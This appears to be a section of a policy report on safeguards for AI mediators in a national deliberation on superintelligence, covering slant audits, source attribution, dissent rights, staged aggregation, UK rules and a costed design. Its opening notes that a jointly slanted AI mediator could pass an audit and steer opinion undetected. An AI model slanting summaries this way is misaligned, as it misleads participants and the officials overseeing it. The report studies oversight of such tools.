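Two mediators with the same slant would pass the audit. If support would be 50 under neutral mediation and both mediators raise it to 55, the difference between them is zero. Adding more groups would not reveal the slant, and it would make the auditor more confident that nothing was wrong.

A third set of groups, with human mediators or no mediator, could reveal the shared five points. The difference wouldn't prove that the AI was slanted, because human mediators have opinions too, and a group without a mediator may follow its loudest member. The AI might also have raised support fairly, by making sure people heard a good argument that the other groups missed. Someone would have to read the statements to find out which explanation was right.

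The Department for Transport compared the themes an AI found in consultation responses with those found by human analysts. The analysts, who hadn't seen the AI's work, identified 165 themes in 9,100 responses to 11 questions. The AI found about 124 of these, or 75%, according to another language model that judged which themes matched. On live consultations, where reviewers started from the AI's list and corrected it, the AI appeared to find 90% of the themes. The increase may partly reflect differences between the consultations and improvements in the models, but the department also recognises that reviewers may have anchored on the AI's suggestions. Human reviewers are a stronger check if they do their own analysis before they see the AI's.

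### Links from each claim to its sources

If a group statement includes the clause "members worry about losing control of AI", an outsider should be able to find the members who expressed that worry. Zaghouani proposes software that divides a statement into clauses and links each clause to the contributions it most resembles. The software then removes those contributions and has the model write the clause again. If the clause changes, the removed contributions probably influenced it. For 50,000 participants, he estimates 12 hours of processing for the links, another 18 for the removal tests, and about $800 in model fees.

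If 300 people make the same point, taking out one person's comment in the removal test changes nothing, and she might wrongly conclude that the mediator ignored her. The software would have to remove all 300 comments together to show their influence. Links also can't show what a statement leaves out. That requires a check that starts from the comments, such as Mahajan's participatory provenance. Links could also expose people, which is why Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution could discourage candour.

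Few existing platforms offer anything similar. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* reports that many AI tools for making sense of the results are visible only to the hosts. People Powered also lists tracking one's own contribution among the ideas it hasn't seen enough examples of.

### The right to amend, dissent or reject

Participants need rules that let them correct a statement. In Zaghouani's design, each person can challenge three clauses per round, and people with less common views can challenge more. If 20% of active participants object, the group has to reconsider the text.

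Zaghouani's example shows a gap in this design. Of 200 people discussing transport, 12 care mainly about access for disabled people. His formula gives each of them nearly five challenges, and in the example one challenge is enough to get a clause rewritten. But if the rewritten clause were still wrong, the 12 couldn't force the group to reconsider, because that takes 40 people. A right to attach a short dissent in their own words would protect them better. Zaghouani also lets facilitators veto any text if they record their reasons. Facilitators who work for the sponsor could use this power to steer the group, so it would be safer to let only the participants reject text.

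None of these rights helps with a better draft that the mediator discarded before anyone saw it.

### Adding up 1,000 opinions in stages

Tessler and colleagues have a plan for 1,000 residents that they call hierarchical aggregation. The mediator would look for common ground at each of 100 tables of ten, then within ten clusters of tables, and finally among the clusters. Researchers had used a similar approach to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3 that could read only about 1,500 words at a time.

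Each step is small enough for a person to check. Tessler and colleagues add that an AI critic can help, because people in an earlier experiment spotted more flaws in summaries when an AI assisted them. A model from a rival developer could act as the critic for each table's statement.

Each stage can also lose information. If the majority decided every stage, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, could determine the final statement. Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, but it also spreads minorities thinly across tables. If 150 of the 1,000 wanted a permanent ban, each table would have one or two of them on average, and they would almost never be a majority. Their view could disappear at the first stage, even though it would have been the third most common opinion out of dozens. Sending each table's dissents up along with its statement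 would prevent this.

The proposal also doesn't specify how a table would vote in the second stage. Its members could read the cluster's drafts and rank them. The reward model could instead predict the ranking from the table's statement, which would be quicker, but the machine would then be inferring the table's preferences from a text it had written itself.

### Rules and standards so far

Weinberg's article, which Carnegie published in May 2026, describes a "near-total standards vacuum". Election technology has international monitoring norms, but there is no established international standard or certification for AI in democratic deliberation. He makes recommendations in four areas:

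- Developers should design tools to preserve minority views. Independent testers should check that the tools protect rare opinions about as well as human analysts do, and a tool that fails shouldn't be used.
- Public bodies should hire people who understand AI and renew contracts only after a proper audit. Organisations such as the OECD should set minimum requirements.
- Participants should be able to see how a tool categorised and weighted their contributions, and correct its summary before decision-makers receive it.
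- Governments and foundations should fund open-source platforms under public control, and the law should govern who can use participants' data.

The first recommendation would be a demanding rule, but no one could apply it without measuring how well human analysts protect rare opinions. The third requires few resources and could start now.

Some rules exist in the UK, where the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which public bodies must publish records of their algorithmic tools. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) confirms that the standard is mandatory for central government and some of its agencies. There were 125 records when OECD.AI published its article *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

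Outsiders can learn from a record that a tool exists and roughly how it works, but the record gives them no power to challenge what the tool produces. According to the record for Consult, there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions, and individual departments handle complaints. But a summary that omits a group's views can still affect what a minister decides.

British courts can also overturn decisions that follow an unfair consultation. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* warns that using AI carries legal risks under the Public Sector Equality Duty and the Gunning principles, which come from case law and require officials to consider responses conscientiously. The institute's *AI in Public Consultation* asks what audit standards would convince a court that officials had done so, but doesn't give an answer. The institute sells quality checks for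 consultations, so it benefits if officials worry about these risks, but DSIT acknowledges similar legal concerns.

A July 2026 OECD report on the subject covers 50 uses of AI in 22 countries, according to The Good Lobby's *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government* (2026). Its recommendations, as summarised by Bertelsmann Stiftung, include letting people challenge the use of AI, keeping non-digital ways to take part, and involving citizens in overseeing the systems. In a deliberation on superintelligence, a non-digital option would help include people who are put off by an AI mediator.

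### Safeguards in use

Some of these safeguards have been used in practice, mostly for summarising consultations. The Department for Transport's tool has analysed 200,000 responses. Officials read a random sample, can see the AI's explanation for each theme, and can change any theme. Transport for London's *AI Public Disclosure Statement* tells respondents that AI may analyse their answers after software removes identifying details.

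Consult has a public record and open-source code. Officials used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Horton (2025) reports in *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* that sorting them took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours is the total, that is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. The UK government said Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they would still review the themes.

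No deployment appears to have combined all the safeguards described above. Consultation tools usually don't have to find agreement, so their designers had less need for rival mediators or a right to reject the text.

### A combined design

A national deliberation on superintelligence could combine these safeguards in six steps:

1. Parliament appoints a commission, with members nominated by both supporters and opponents of superintelligence. The commission registers the question, "Should anyone be allowed to build superintelligence, and if so, when and under what conditions?", and promises to publish the result.
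2. The two sides write the briefing within three months. Independent scientists add any important position that both sides left out.
3. An auditor compares two AI mediators from different developers with trained human mediators, using 250 groups of five for each. At least one of the AI mediators is an open model that a public body runs, and neither changes afterwards.
4. A lottery selects 1,000 people, who deliberate at 100 tables of ten for 30 hours over two months. They talk to each other with human moderators, and the AI mediators only draft statements. People who object to AI can join tables where humans do the drafting.
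5. Each table's statement goes to the next stage with its dissents and links to its sources. Independent analysts also read all 1,000 opinions and write their own summary before they see the AI's.
6. Members vote on the final statement, with "no agreed statement" as an option, and rate their support from 0 to 100. They do both again a month later.

The available figures allow a rough estimate of part of the cost:

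| Item | Calculation | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit participants | 3,750 people for one hour at $12–$15 | $45,000–$56,000 |
| Human mediators in the audit | Zaghouani's $2,000–$3,000 per 150 people, for 1,250 people | $17,000–$25,000 |
| Members of the deliberation | 1,000 people for 30 hours at $12–$15 | $360,000–$450,000 |
| Reading 1,000 opinions | Department for Transport's one to five hours per 100 responses | 10–50 hours of work |

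The total comes to between $420,000 and $530,000, plus probably a few thousand dollars for running the models. This excludes table moderators, experts, recruitment and interpreters. If members met in person, travel and hotels could easily cost more than everything in the table. The process would take about eight months, assuming three for the briefing, two for the audit, two for the deliberation and one before the second vote.

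The audit has to come first because the deliberation is too small to test its own mediators. With 50 tables for each mediator, and the same variation between groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The commission should also decide beforehand what would make it abandon the AI mediators. For example, if either differed from the human mediators by more than five points and nobody could explain why, human drafters would replace both.

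Even if both mediators passed, the audit's margin of error would be about 3.5 points. If members' average support for allowing superintelligence were 52, the commission should report that it couldn't tell whether a neutral process would have produced an average above or below 50.
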